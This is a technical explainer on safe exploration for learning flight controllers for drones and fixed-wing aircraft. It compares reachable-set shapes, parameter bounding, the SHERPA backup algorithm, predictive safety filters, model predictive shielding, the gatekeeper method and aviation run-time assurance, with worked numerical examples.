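Suppose the quadrotor again starts from rest, but this time its acceleration may change from one half-second step to the next, within the same range. After three steps, the possible combinations of distance and speed form a six-sided zonotope with one generator for each step. The table compares its area with those of the smallest box and the smallest ellipse around it, to show how closely each one fits. It also lists how many numbers each shape requires, using the formulas for ellipsoids and zonotopes from Althoff, Frehse and Girard.

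| Shape | Numbers stored for n state variables | With six state variables | Area in the example (m × m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n | 12 | 0.219 |
| Ellipsoid | n(n + 3)/2 | 27 | 0.081 |
| Zonotope with p generators | n(p + 1) | 78 if p = 12 | 0.065 |

The ellipse has a much smaller area than the box, but it extends slightly further in distance, to 0.70 m instead of 0.675 m. The box is therefore the better choice if the only concern is a wall ahead. The zonotope is exact in this example. It can also be exact for accelerating and then braking if the controller treats the constant but unknown acceleration as an extra state variable, because the generator then links strong acceleration to strong braking.

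Each prediction step usually applies a linear approximation of the dynamics to the set and then adds the possible disturbances. This addition is a *Minkowski sum*, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. For zonotopes, both operations give exactly another zonotope. Holzinger and Althoff give the computational complexity as order n³ for the linear map and n for the sum. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the controller has to enclose it in a new one at every step, which adds error. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control* (Pollack, 2019) illustrates such a scheme, in which a linear model moves the ellipsoid and an upper estimate of the model's error enlarges it.

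Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, and the overlap of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, which is inconvenient when a sensor reading rules out part of the predicted set. Each prediction step also adds generators, so the controller eventually has to replace the set with a simpler and somewhat larger one. *Constrained zonotopes* add equations linking the scaling factors and can represent overlaps exactly, but they need more storage and simplification.

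Zonotopes make reachability analysis fast for large linear models. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss computed reachable sets with up to 100 state variables within a few seconds in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, even though the entries of the system matrix were intervals. Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which compute safe sets on a grid, become impractical with far fewer variables. A few seconds is too long for a decision in flight, but a drone's position model has only about six variables, so its reachable sets should take less time to compute.

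### Where the bounds come from

None of these shapes can correct a wrong range for the parameters. The simplest source of a range is engineering knowledge. In their fixed-wing simulation, Mannucci and colleagues assume that the elevator's effect is within 5% of its nominal value. For the quadrotor in the room, such a range can be very sensitive to tilt. A quadrotor that holds its height and has negligible drag accelerates sideways at g·tan(θ), where g is gravitational acceleration and θ is the tilt angle. The range of 0.24 to 0.6 m/s² corresponds to tilts of 1.4° to 3.5°, so an uncertainty of about two degrees in the tilt would account for all of it.

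The controller can also estimate the parameters in flight. De Buysscher and colleagues do this with ordinary least squares:

θ̂ = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀb.

Each row of P contains a measured state and the action taken there, b contains the states that followed, and θ̂ contains the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. De Buysscher and colleagues derive an uncertainty for the model from the remaining errors, called *residuals*.

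Suppose the quadrotor pitches forward for five half-second steps and gains 0.19, 0.21, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18 m/s. The least-squares estimate of its acceleration is 0.40 m/s², and the largest residual is 0.02 m/s per step, or 0.04 m/s². If the controller uses this residual as its bound, the acceleration range shrinks from 0.24–0.6 to 0.36–0.44 m/s². The predicted speed after five steps from rest is now between 0.90 and 1.10 m/s, so the controller can allow the command it previously had to reject.

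This range depends on five measurements, and the next error could be larger than any seen in them. The data also have to be informative. If the quadrotor never pitches, they contain no information about its acceleration, and PᵀP has no inverse. De Buysscher and colleagues add a random signal to the actions to avoid this, but their safety filter removes the signal whenever the filter intervenes, which can make the estimate less certain again.

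There is also no estimate at the start. In a simulated system of three masses joined by springs and dampers, the first estimate took 5.8 seconds, and the safety filter was inactive until then. De Buysscher and colleagues call this a major drawback. A quadrotor flying at 1 m/s would reach a wall from the centre of the room in less time than that. The controller therefore needs a cautious range based on engineering knowledge until it has enough data to narrow that range.

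A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the unknown quantity at every state. The standard deviation is usually small near past measurements and larger elsewhere. The controller can use the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ as its bound, where the designer chooses β. If the mean acceleration is 0.40 m/s² and σ is 0.02 m/s², β = 3 gives a range of 0.34 to 0.46 m/s². At a speed the quadrotor has not yet tried, σ might be 0.08 m/s². With the same mean, the range would be 0.16 to 0.64 m/s², which is wider than the original engineering range.

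In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014) use a Gaussian process to learn a quadrotor's unknown dynamics. They warn that less conservative constraints may fail to preserve safety if the learned model is inaccurate, so they also check the model during flight.

### At one point, over a region and over time

If an error follows a normal distribution, it stays within three standard deviations of the mean 99.7% of the time. But this applies to one variable at one moment, and a successful flight in the room lasts 300 steps. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance that at least one of them falls outside the bound is about 56%. To keep this chance below 1% even if the errors are not independent, the designer can limit the chance at each step to 1 in 30,000. This requires about 4.15 standard deviations instead of 3,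 which makes every interval 38% wider. The calculation also assumes that the errors are normally distributed, but real disturbances often produce extreme values more frequently than a normal distribution does.

The bound must also hold at states the aircraft has not visited, because a predicted set contains many states. Measurements alone cannot guarantee this, since the unknown effect could change sharply between two measured points. The designer therefore has to assume a limit on how fast it can change, and the data cannot prove that this limit is right. Suppose the quadrotor measures a disturbance of 0.10 m/s² at one place, and the disturbance cannot change by more than 0.2 m/s² per metre. Half a metre away, it is at most 0.20 m/s². *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) relies on this kind of regularity to learn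 about the dynamics without leaving a region estimated to be safe, and its guarantees hold with high probability.

Even a bound that now holds everywhere may fail later if the aircraft changes. The linear models of De Buysscher and colleagues have constant parameters, so more data should improve the estimate. But if a battery drains or a propeller wears, old measurements no longer describe the aircraft accurately, and a controller that averages old and new data will respond late to the change.

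### A drone in a narrowing canyon

Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tested on a real drone how much an updated bound can reduce conservatism. They flew a Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadrotor, through a narrowing artificial canyon. The air pushed down by the rotors bounced off the canyon walls and disturbed the flight. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position and velocity. Inside the canyon, the target moved 5 cm at a time and stayed in place for at least ten seconds before each move.

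At every step, the controller calculated the disturbance as the difference between the measured state and the state predicted by a simple model without disturbances. A regression model, updated during flight, predicted the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps from recent states, actions and disturbances. The bounds on the disturbance were the mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

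With this bound, a safety filter computed a zonotope of the states the learning controller's proposed action could lead to. The filter allowed the action if the zonotope did not touch an obstacle and the drone could return to its current state. Otherwise a conventional controller, a linear quadratic regulator, flew the drone for that step, and the learning controller skipped its training update. For comparison, Hadjiloizou and colleagues ran the same system with a fixed worst-case bound on the disturbance and made five flights with each version.

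Hadjiloizou and colleagues divided the canyon area into 2 cm cells and calculated the share of proposed actions that the filter classified as safe in each cell the drone had visited. The average share was 63.1% with the updated bound and 24.99% with the fixed one. The learning controller could therefore act and train much more often with the updated bound, especially near the narrow end.

These percentages do not measure how often the drone would have crashed or how often the filter was right, because a filter that approved every action would score 100%. They also do not show that the drone learned a better way to fly, because Hadjiloizou and colleagues trained the learning controller only to imitate the conventional one.

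The disturbance can also exceed the bound. The controller made 50 decisions per second, so even if the disturbance were normally distributed and the predicted mean and standard deviation were exactly right, each disturbance variable would fall outside three standard deviations about eight times a minute. Many of these deviations would be too small or too brief to matter, but a sudden push would matter more. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say their method does not natively handle a person abruptly pushing the drone in flight, although they expect an extended version could handle wind gusts.

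### When the aircraft leaves its bounds

The safety argument depends on the true dynamics staying within the bounds. If they do not, the predicted set may exclude the state the aircraft reaches, and so may a larger or more precisely computed set of the same kind.

Even a weak gust can cause a crash. Suppose the least capable quadrotor is flying at 1 m/s towards a wall 2.5 m away and brakes at 0.24 m/s². The bounding model correctly predicts that it will stop within 2.08 m in still air. But if a gust pushes it towards the wall at 0.1 m/s² for the first two seconds, the quadrotor needs 2.80 m to stop and hits the wall unless the controller switches to a turn in time. The room model has no term for wind, so it cannot include this outcome.

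Damage can take an aircraft outside the bound, depending on its acceleration beforehand. Suppose chipped propellers reduce a quadrotor's acceleration by a third. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 m/s² stays within the range, so the predictions still hold. A drop from 0.30 to 0.20 m/s² ends below the range, and stopping from 1 m/s then takes 2.5 m, more than the predicted maximum of 2.08 m.

Losing a whole rotor is worse because the model then has the wrong form. A quadrotor with three working rotors generally spins even without a command to turn, but the room model sets the turning rate to exactly zero when there is no such command. Widening the range of 45° to 60° per second would not help, because it applies only to commanded turns.

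Ice builds up more slowly. On a fixed-wing aircraft, it adds weight and drag and lowers the angle of attack at which the wing stalls. The 5% range for the elevator may then be too narrow, and the stall limit that the controller received before the flight may be too high.

The controller can detect some of these changes by checking whether each measured state lies in the set it predicted. A state outside the set shows that the model or the measurement is wrong, but passing this check does not show that the next prediction will be right. Small violations are also hard to detect. The quadrotor with an acceleration of 0.20 m/s² gains 0.10 m/s in its first half second, which is only 0.02 m/s less than the model's minimum, and sensor noise could easily hide that difference.

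A designer can widen the range from the start, but this also restricts ordinary flight. To cover the gust in the example, the lowest braking acceleration would have to fall from 0.24 to 0.14 m/s². The highest speed from which braking within the warning range is certain to be enough would fall from 1.10 to 0.84 m/s, even without wind.

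## Allowing an action only when a way back exists

If a predicted set contains no fatal states, the aircraft should survive the next few steps, but it may be in a lead-to-fatal state by the end of them. Predicting further ahead would reveal more of these states, but the predicted sets would grow until almost every action looked dangerous. SHERPA keeps the predictions short and allows an action only if the controller has also found a *backup*, a sequence of further actions that would bring the aircraft close to a state it has already visited.

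Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *SHERPA* (2015). A 2018 paper by Mannucci and colleagues reports that, in an early simulated demonstration, SHERPA kept a simplified quadrotor out of dangerous states. The paper also adds OptiSHERPA for systems too complex for SHERPA. For the quadrotor in the room, Mannucci and colleagues replaced the backup search with a ranking of actions that needs less computation, but the same quadrotor can still illustrate what SHERPA's condition requires.

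### How SHERPA checks an action

Besides the bounding model and the warning function, the designer gives SHERPA the kinds of failure to avoid, such as collisions. At each time step, SHERPA works roughly as follows, based on the description by Pollack:

```
x = present state          u = action the learning controller proposes
S = states believed safe   V = states already visited
B = stored backup

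add x to V
if the warning is off at x, add the neighbourhood it covers to S
repeat up to a fixed number of times:
    predict the set X1 that u could lead to from x
    if X1 lies entirely in S:
        repeat up to a fixed number of times:
            draw a random sequence C of further actions
            predict the sets that C could lead to from X1
            if they all lie in S and the last one is close enough:
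                store C as B, apply u, end this time step
    replace u with another action
follow B, and meanwhile search for a new backup from where B ends
```

The last line is the fallback. The controller found the stored backup one step earlier, for every state the previous action could lead to. If the bounding model is right, the aircraft is now in one of those states, so the backup still works.

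"Close enough" has an exact meaning, the *closeness condition*. For every state x in the last predicted set, there must be a visited state xₚ such that

x − xₚ lies in [ε],

where [ε] is an interval that sets a tolerance for each state variable. Alternatively, every x may lie within a tolerance [δ] of an equilibrium, a state that the aircraft can hold, such as hover. The designer has to choose both tolerances by judgement. If they are too narrow, the search rarely succeeds. If they are too wide, a backup may end far from anything the aircraft has experienced.

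The condition can be very strict. In the room, the quadrotor is hovering and the learning controller proposes pitching forward for one half-second step. The obvious backup is to pitch backward for one step. Hover at any position is an equilibrium, so only the final speed matters. With an acceleration range of 0.24 to 0.6 m/s² and no pitch delay, the interval calculation gives a final speed between −0.18 and 0.18 m/s. If the tolerance is 0.1 m/s, SHERPA rejects this backup. Longer sequences do not help because every further pitch command widens the interval. The quadrotor could therefore never begin to move forward at the start of the flight, when hover is the only state it has visited. With the narrower range of 0.36 to 0.44 m/s² from the five measurements in the earlier example, the final speed is between −0.04 and 0.04 m/s, and SHERPA accepts the action.

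SHERPA is strict partly because it uses a fixed sequence. If the quadrotor has to turn 180° but its turning rate is only known to be between 45° and 60° per second, the turn takes between three and four seconds. A backup that turns for 3.5 seconds turns it anywhere from 157.5° to 210°. A controller that measures the heading could stop turning at about the right moment. SHERPA's prediction does not include such corrections, so SHERPA rejects some actions from which a controller with feedback could easily recover.

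### Ergodicity and the return condition

The idea of requiring a way back is older than SHERPA. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) restricts the learning program to policies that are likely to preserve a way back. Most exploration methods with proven performance instead assume *ergodicity*, the property that a system can eventually get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. This assumption makes every mistake reversible, so it is false for a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash.

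In their definition, the aircraft leaves a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy until a random *recall time* T, for example because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy satisfies

Pr(the aircraft reaches s₀ from its state at time T) ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for the aircraft's random motion, the recall time and the program's uncertainty about how the world works. For example, if δ = 0.95 and the program's beliefs about the world are accurate, an operator who recalls the helicopter would get it back at least 95% of the time.

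Moldovan and Abbeel also show that some simpler definitions of safety fail, including one that labels individual states or actions as safe. In their counter-example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One can return with probability 0.8, but the other repeats a risky action until it is certain to end up somewhere with no exit. Safety therefore depends on the whole policy, including how often the aircraft visits a state.

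The same return policy has to work in every possible version of the world, or at least in enough of them to reach probability δ. SHERPA similarly requires one backup that works for every motion the bounding model allows. Another definition requires only that a way back exists in each version, which is not enough if the route differs between versions and the aircraft does not know which version it is in.

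Planning with an average of the possible worlds is also not enough. For example, a door on the way back may be either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying eventually gets through. In reality, the robot has only a 50% chance of ever getting through, however often it tries.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the probability of return with a lower bound that is much easier to compute. Their program first finds a good return policy, then finds the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above δ. It repeats both steps after each move. The program explored simulated terrain of up to 50 by 100 squares.

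The lower bound makes the program conservative. On one of the smaller maps, the explorer could move east, but the way back crossed an unseen square that would block it at one of five possible heights. The true chance of being able to return was therefore 0.8. The program calculated the risk of failure as 0.4, twice the true value, so it made the move only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

SHERPA also requires a way back, but it uses the bounding model instead of probabilities, any visited state instead of the home state, and a short sequence of actions instead of a return policy. These changes make the check local, so the controller does not have to plan the whole exploration at once.

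### Why returning should keep the aircraft safe

If the aircraft can return to exactly the same state it visited earlier, none of the states on that loop are lead-to-fatal. It has already flown from the earlier state to its present one without failing, so once it is back it can repeat the same actions, follow the same path and return again, indefinitely. SHERPA therefore needs to predict only as far as the return to the earlier state.

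This argument holds only if the bounding model contains the aircraft's true motion throughout the backup, the visited state is still as safe as it was the last time, and the search finds a backup whenever one exists.

If the bounding model is wrong, an action and its backup may fail together. When a gust pushes the aircraft outside the set the model predicted, the controller can detect this and stop accepting new actions. But it calculated the stored backup with the same model, and the gust may still be blowing. A backup therefore protects well against bad decisions by the learning controller, but much less well against errors in the bounding model.

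The second premise is that the visited state is still safe. Even if nothing has changed, the tolerance in the closeness condition weakens the argument, because the aircraft returns only to a state near the visited one. In the room, the least capable quadrotor might have flown straight at a wall at 1.0 m/s, with neutral pitch, and started to turn 1.3 m away from it. The quarter turn takes 1.27 m, so it just avoids the wall. With tolerances of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, a backup may later bring it to 1.2 m from the same wall at 1.1 m/s. The quarter turn would then take 1.40 m and braking in a straight line 2.52 m, so the quadrotor would hit the wall. A designer could require a wider margin near fatal states, but the controller lacks exact information about where those are.

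The search for a backup is the weakest part in practice. SHERPA draws sequences at random and stops after a fixed number of attempts, so it may miss a backup that exists. One failed search does no harm because the controller still has the stored backup, but that backup ends within a few steps, and the controller needs a new one by then. The aircraft could repeat its earlier actions if it has returned exactly to a visited state, but repeating them may not be safe if it is only nearby.

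### Aircraft that cannot stop, draining batteries and wind

A quadrotor can usually end its backup in hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. To return to the same position with the same heading, it has to fly a loop. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30°, the smallest level circle is 79 m across and takes about 17 seconds. A half turn is not enough because it leaves the aircraft facing the opposite direction, which is a different state. SHERPA would have to predict the whole circle with an uncertain model, and the final set would probably be too wide to satisfy the closeness condition.

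The designer can leave horizontal position out of the state if the only dangers are stalling and leaving an altitude band. Steady level flight is then an equilibrium, and the aircraft can get back to it much more quickly. This works in open sky but not among buildings, where flying straight ahead eventually ends in a collision. There, it is more practical to give the controller a prepared circle in clear airspace to return to. The small airplane in LaValle's cave has no such circle once it is inside, so it should not enter.

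The loop argument fails for a draining battery, because the aircraft never returns to the same charge without recharging. If the state leaves out the charge, SHERPA can keep finding backups until the motors stop. Including the charge makes the condition very strict. On a quadrotor with 15 minutes of flight time, a tolerance of 1% of the charge allows a return only to states from about the last nine seconds. Even then, the battery can run out, because each backup may end with 1% less charge than the state it returns to. After 100 such returns, all of which satisfy the condition, the battery is empty, so the aircraft also needs a way back to a charger.

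Wind can change how much charge the way back takes. A drone with an airspeed of 8 m/s and 15 minutes of charge might set out with a 3 m/s tailwind. It covers the ground at 11 m/s on the way out and 5 m/s on the way home, so it has to turn back after 281 seconds, 3.1 km from its base. If the wind rises to 6 m/s as it turns, it flies home at 2 m/s and needs about 26 minutes to get there, but it has about ten minutes of charge left. If the planner had allowed for winds of up to 6 m/s on the way home, the drone would have turned back at 1.5 km. That wider bound would have got the drone home, but it would also roughly halve its range whenever the wind stays the same.

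A 5 m/s wind carries the circling airplane about 83 m over the ground during each 17-second circle, more than the circle's diameter. Unless the pilot or controller corrects for this drift, the airplane may leave the airspace that was clear at the start.

### SHERPA on one mass and on three

Pollack tested SHERPA on simulated masses joined by springs and dampers. The learning controller applied forces to make the masses follow a reference signal, and the outermost mass had to stay within a position limit. A distance sensor on this mass gave a warning within 0.2 m of the fatal states. Pollack expressed the model's uncertainty as a percentage by which every entry in its matrices could differ from its true value. He set it to zero for the two tests described here, one with three masses and one with a single mass, so SHERPA had an exact model of the motion. He used 1% and 25% for OptiSHERPA.

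| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of a run | 2,000 steps (20 s) |
| Tolerance around visited states | 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s for each mass |
| Actions tried per search | up to 10 |
| Backups tried per action | up to 30 |
| Length of a backup | up to 60 steps (0.6 s), in blocks of 20 |
| Force on each mass in a backup | −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5 N |
| States stored for the closeness condition | one in every 10 |

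With three masses, only two of ten runs lasted the full 20 seconds. The others crashed, even though the model was exact. In the example run that Pollack describes, SHERPA intervened throughout because it had used up its attempts without finding a new backup and had to follow the stored one, not because the sensor detected danger. Eventually the stored backup ended before the search found another. The controller then repeated its last action, and the system entered a lead-to-fatal state and crashed.

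The attempts to confirm that the system was safe often made it unsafe, even though the learning controller could already have kept the masses safe by itself. Pollack notes that the controller had learned the optimal control law but almost never used it because SHERPA kept taking over.

The example run with a single mass was safe throughout. The mass started at high speed, so SHERPA immediately intervened, pushing it in one direction and then in the other. It then returned control to the learning controller and found a backup at every later step. This system was easier because it was stable without control and had fewer state variables and forces.

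Finding a backup is much harder with three masses than with one, partly because there are far more possible sequences. Each block of a backup applies one of five forces to each mass. With one mass and three blocks, there are 5³ = 125 possible sequences, so 30 attempts can cover almost a quarter of them. With three masses, there are 125³, or about two million. While the controller follows a 60-step backup, it can test up to 18,000 sequences for the next one, which is less than 1% of the total. The backup also has to bring three positions and three speeds within tolerance at once, rather than one of each.

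These are only ten runs with one set of search settings, and a more systematic search might do better. But they are strong evidence that a correct bounding model is not enough. Pollack also did not limit computing time to what would be available in real time, so the search would be even harder to run on a small drone.

### Preparing the way back before flight

Several later methods avoid the random search by having the designer prepare part of the recovery in advance. The controller then only has to verify that the aircraft can reach a region where a trusted controller can keep it safe indefinitely. These methods require more prior knowledge than SHERPA does.

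The *predictive safety filter* combines the check and the search in one optimisation problem. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use a statistical model f of the aircraft. If the learning controller proposes an action u in state x, the filter looks for a plan of n actions v₀ to vₙ₋₁ that solves

minimise ‖u − v₀‖

subject to

μ₀ = x and μᵢ₊₁ = f(μᵢ, vᵢ),

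μᵢ in Xᵢ and vᵢ in Uᵢ,

E(μᵢ, vᵢ) inside Eᵢ,

μₙ in Z.

Here μᵢ is the expected state after i steps. Xᵢ and Uᵢ contain the allowed states and actions, with margins for prediction errors. E is the set that should contain the model's error with a chosen probability, and Eᵢ is the largest error the plan may allow for at that step. This limit keeps the plan away from states where the model is too uncertain. Z is a *terminal safe set*, also with a margin, in which a prepared controller can keep the aircraft safe.

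The filter applies only v₀ and then solves the problem again at the next step. If u is safe, v₀ equals u. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to u that still leaves a safe plan. If it cannot find a new plan, it solves the problem with a shorter and shorter horizon, so the aircraft continues towards the terminal set along its earlier plan. When that plan ends, the prepared controller takes over. Under the method's assumptions, the aircraft obeys all limits throughout the flight with at least the chosen probability. This is a much stronger guarantee than the same probability for each step.

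Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrate the filter on a simulated pendulum that must swing up without overshooting, starting with only a little data from near the bottom. The filter must be given the state limits in advance, so in this form it does not discover new ones. The terminal set can be small, such as a region around a stable steady state, but the aircraft must be able to reach it within n steps.

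*Model predictive shielding* uses a simpler check. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) assumes that the designer has a *backup policy* and a set of *invariant states* from which this policy keeps the aircraft safe forever. At each step, the shield simulates the learned action and then the backup policy for up to N steps. If the simulated aircraft reaches an invariant state without first becoming unsafe, the shield allows the learned action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy for one step and checks again.

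The proof starts with the aircraft in an invariant state, from which the backup policy can keep it safe. The shield allows a learned action only if the backup policy can still recover the aircraft afterwards, and following the backup policy also keeps recovery possible. The shield can therefore stop a check at any time without making the aircraft unsafe. In SHERPA, by contrast, the controller has no backup after too many failed searches.

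The backup policy can combine a recovery policy, which steers the vehicle toward an equilibrium such as hover, with a second controller that holds it there. The recovery policy may come from reinforcement learning and does not need its own proof, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the shield reject more actions but does not cause a crash. However, Bastani assumes exactly known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception of obstacles. The exact acceleration of the quadrotor in the room is not known, so the guarantee would not apply to it without an extra margin.

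The shield and the predictive safety filter respond differently to the same unsafe action. Suppose the least capable quadrotor is 2.8 m from a wall and flying towards it at 1.0 m/s. The learning controller might command an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² for half a second, after which the quadrotor could no longer brake in time. If both methods use the true braking acceleration and rely on braking in a straight line, the shield would reject the command and start braking at once. The filter would reduce the acceleration to about 0.1 m/s², the highest value that still leaves room to stop. The filter interferes less, but it has to solve an optimisation problem, while the shield only has to run a simulation.

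### Checking the way back in surroundings seen during flight

*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes the *gatekeeper* algorithm, which is designed for places the aircraft has not mapped. The aircraft uses its sensors to build a *perceived safe set*, which changes as it flies. It also has a *backup set*, in which it can remain safely despite disturbances. Each new candidate trajectory follows the planned mission for a while and then a backup trajectory that ends in the backup set. If the whole trajectory stays in the perceived safe set, the aircraft commits to it. Otherwise it continues along the last trajectory it committed to, which also ends in the backup set.

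A quadrotor that enters an unfamiliar corridor would fly only at speeds from which it can stop within the space it has already seen. As it sees more of the corridor, it can commit to longer trajectories. A new obstacle in unseen space does not invalidate the plan, because the plan never relied on that space. But the safety guarantee holds only if the perceived safe set is correct and stays correct while the aircraft follows the trajectory. If the camera misses a cable or a person walks into the path, the committed trajectory may be unsafe.

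Naveed and colleagues also adapt the method to batteries. The perceived safe set becomes all states in which the battery is not empty, and the backup set becomes the area around a charging station. The drone continues its mission only if it could still reach the charger afterwards. This solves the problem with SHERPA's condition, which counts a return to any earlier place as safe. When several drones share one charger, the planner also spaces out their arrivals and calls some back early if necessary.

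Another version limits the use of any resource that the aircraft can renew in certain places. One example is the allowed error in its estimated position. The error grows as the aircraft navigates by camera and shrinks near a known landmark. To find backup trajectories quickly, the planner grows branching paths outwards from the places where the aircraft can renew the resource. From almost anywhere, the planner then only has to connect the aircraft's position to a nearby branch that leads back to one of these places.

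The group tested the basic method and the battery version on its own 0.82 kg quadrotor, which can hover for 15 minutes. It tested the shared charger with three of these quadrotors. These tests show that the methods run on real drones, but the overview does not report failure rates, so the tests give little evidence of how often the assumptions hold in flight.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Where the way back ends | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
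|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Bounding model, warning range, kinds of failure | Near a visited state or an equilibrium | No fatal states as long as the search keeps finding backups |
| Predictive safety filter | Statistical model, limits on states and actions, terminal safe set and its controller | Terminal safe set | All limits hold throughout the flight with a chosen probability |
| Model predictive shielding | Exact dynamics, accurate perception, backup policy, invariant states | Invariant states, such as hover | Safe at all times |
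| gatekeeper | Model of the aircraft, way to plan backup trajectories, rule for the backup set, reliable sensing of safe space | Backup set, such as the area around a charger | A safe committed trajectory is always available |

SHERPA needs the least preparation, but this is less of an advantage than it seems. A quadrotor with roughly known dynamics can recover by stopping and hovering, so its designer can use one of the other methods. SHERPA would be most useful for an aircraft so poorly understood that nobody can prepare a recovery controller. But the bounds for such an aircraft would also be wide, which makes it very hard to find a backup that satisfies the closeness condition.

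### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have a similar problem with any controller too complex to verify completely. One solution is *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches the controller during flight and switches to a simpler, trusted one before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. A well-known example is the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system. It predicts a recovery manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up, and takes over from the pilot when any further delay would make that manoeuvre too late.

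Model predictive shielding has almost the same structure, with a learned policy in place of the complex controller or the pilot. Engineers don't have to prove that the learned policy is safe, and it can keep changing after they have approved the rest of the system. They do have to show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller work, along with the sensors and models these parts use. The predictive safety filter and gatekeeper divide the system in a similar way, but they compute their recovery plans during flight, so engineers also have to verify the software that computes them.

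SHERPA is harder to approve in this way because it searches for its recovery during the flight. Engineers can test a fixed pull-up manoeuvre over the whole range of speeds and altitudes, but they cannot test a random sequence that the controller has not yet drawn. They could test how often the search succeeds, and in Pollack's three-mass runs it failed far too often. A monitor also needs a recovery that is safe even when it takes over unnecessarily. Pollack's system crashed after unnecessary interventions in those runs, whereas an F-16 can fly on after an unneeded pull-up.

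## Ranking actions by safety when no way back can be guaranteed

SHERPA allows an action only after its search has found a complete way back, and in most of Pollack's three-mass runs the search did not find one in time. The Delft group also tried a weaker rule, in which the controller ranks the available commands by how safe their predicted results look and takes the best one, even if none has a proven way back. Later methods have replaced this approach, but how it failed in tests is still instructive.

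### Control that acts slowly through several states

A way back is hardest to find when a command affects the dangerous quantity only through several others. In the fixed-wing simulation by Mannucci and colleagues, the danger is mainly a matter of altitude, but the only control is the elevator:

ḣ = 300(θ − α)

θ̇ = q

α̇ = −0.64α + 0.938q − 0.0014δ

q̇ = −1.568α − 0.879q − 0.1137δ

Here h is the altitude in feet, θ the pitch angle, α the angle of attack and q the pitch rate, all as deviations from level flight. A dot means a rate of change. The elevator deflection δ is in degrees and the other angles are in radians. The flight path angle, θ − α, is positive in a climb.

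If the aircraft is flying level and the controller applies the strongest nose-up deflection, −4°, the equations give:

| Time (s) | Pitch rate (°/s) | Angle of attack (°) | Flight path angle (°) | Altitude gained (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 5.1 | 11.9 |

After half a second, the nose is rising quickly, but the aircraft has climbed less than two inches. If it starts in a 4° descent, the same deflection takes about 1.3 seconds to stop the descent, and the aircraft loses about 20 ft. By then the angle of attack is almost 10° above its normal value and the nose is still rising, so the aircraft is not yet back in steady flight.

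A backup for this aircraft would have to raise the nose, lower it again and stop the rotation, each at about the right moment. SHERPA's closeness condition requires all four variables to be within tolerance at the end, and a random sequence of deflections rarely achieves that. The manoeuvre also takes seconds, during which the predicted set keeps growing. Pollack explains the alternative by reasoning that if the search is unlikely to find a proper backup, the least bad sequence is still better than none.

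### From tiles to a graph

The 2016 method does most of its predicting before the flight. It divides the state space into equal boxes, or *tiles*, and works out which tiles each action could lead to from each tile. In the room, a tile covers 0.5 m by 0.5 m of floor, 0.12 m/s of speed, 18° of heading and one pitch setting. For the fixed-wing aircraft, it covers 6.4 ft of altitude, 3.6° of pitch, about 1.1° of angle of attack and 7.2° per second of pitch rate. The result is a *graph*, in which the tiles are points and the actions are links between them:

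```
before the flight:
    for every tile T and every action u:
        predict all states that u could lead to from T in one time step
        if any of them lies outside the grid: delete u at T
        otherwise: link T to every tile that the predicted states touch

at every time step:
    for every action u and every length k from 3 to 5 steps:
        follow the links for u from the present tile k times
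        if a link is missing: discard the command
        otherwise: score the tiles where the command could end
    apply the first step of the command with the best score
    update the scores with the new state and the new warning
```

One action can link a tile to several others because the bounding model predicts a set of states. Each command repeats one action for three, four or five steps, which gives 15 candidates for the quadrotor's five actions and 12 for the aircraft's four. Mannucci and colleagues argue that mixing actions in such a short time might just have conflicting effects.

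Tiles of equal size make the links quick to compute. If a variable changes by at least a and at most b in one step and the tiles are w wide, its tile number changes by at least a/w, rounded down, and at most b/w, rounded up. But the rounding can exaggerate motion. A quadrotor flying at 0.1 m/s moves 0.05 m in a half-second step, yet in the graph it can move a whole 0.5 m tile each step, as if it were flying at 1 m/s. A shorter time step makes the exaggeration worse unless the tiles shrink too.

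### Two ways to score a command

The *operative metric* gives each tile one of four values:

| Tile | Value | When the tile gets this value |
|---|---|---|
| Visited | 1 | The aircraft has been in it |
| Safe | 0 | It lies entirely within range of a reading without a warning |
| Unknown | −100 | At the start |
| Suspect | −1,000,000 | It was unknown and lies at least partly within range of a warning |

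A command's score is the average value of the tiles where it could end. Because the gaps between the values are large, the controller avoids suspect tiles first and unknown tiles second. It only slightly prefers visited tiles to safe ones.

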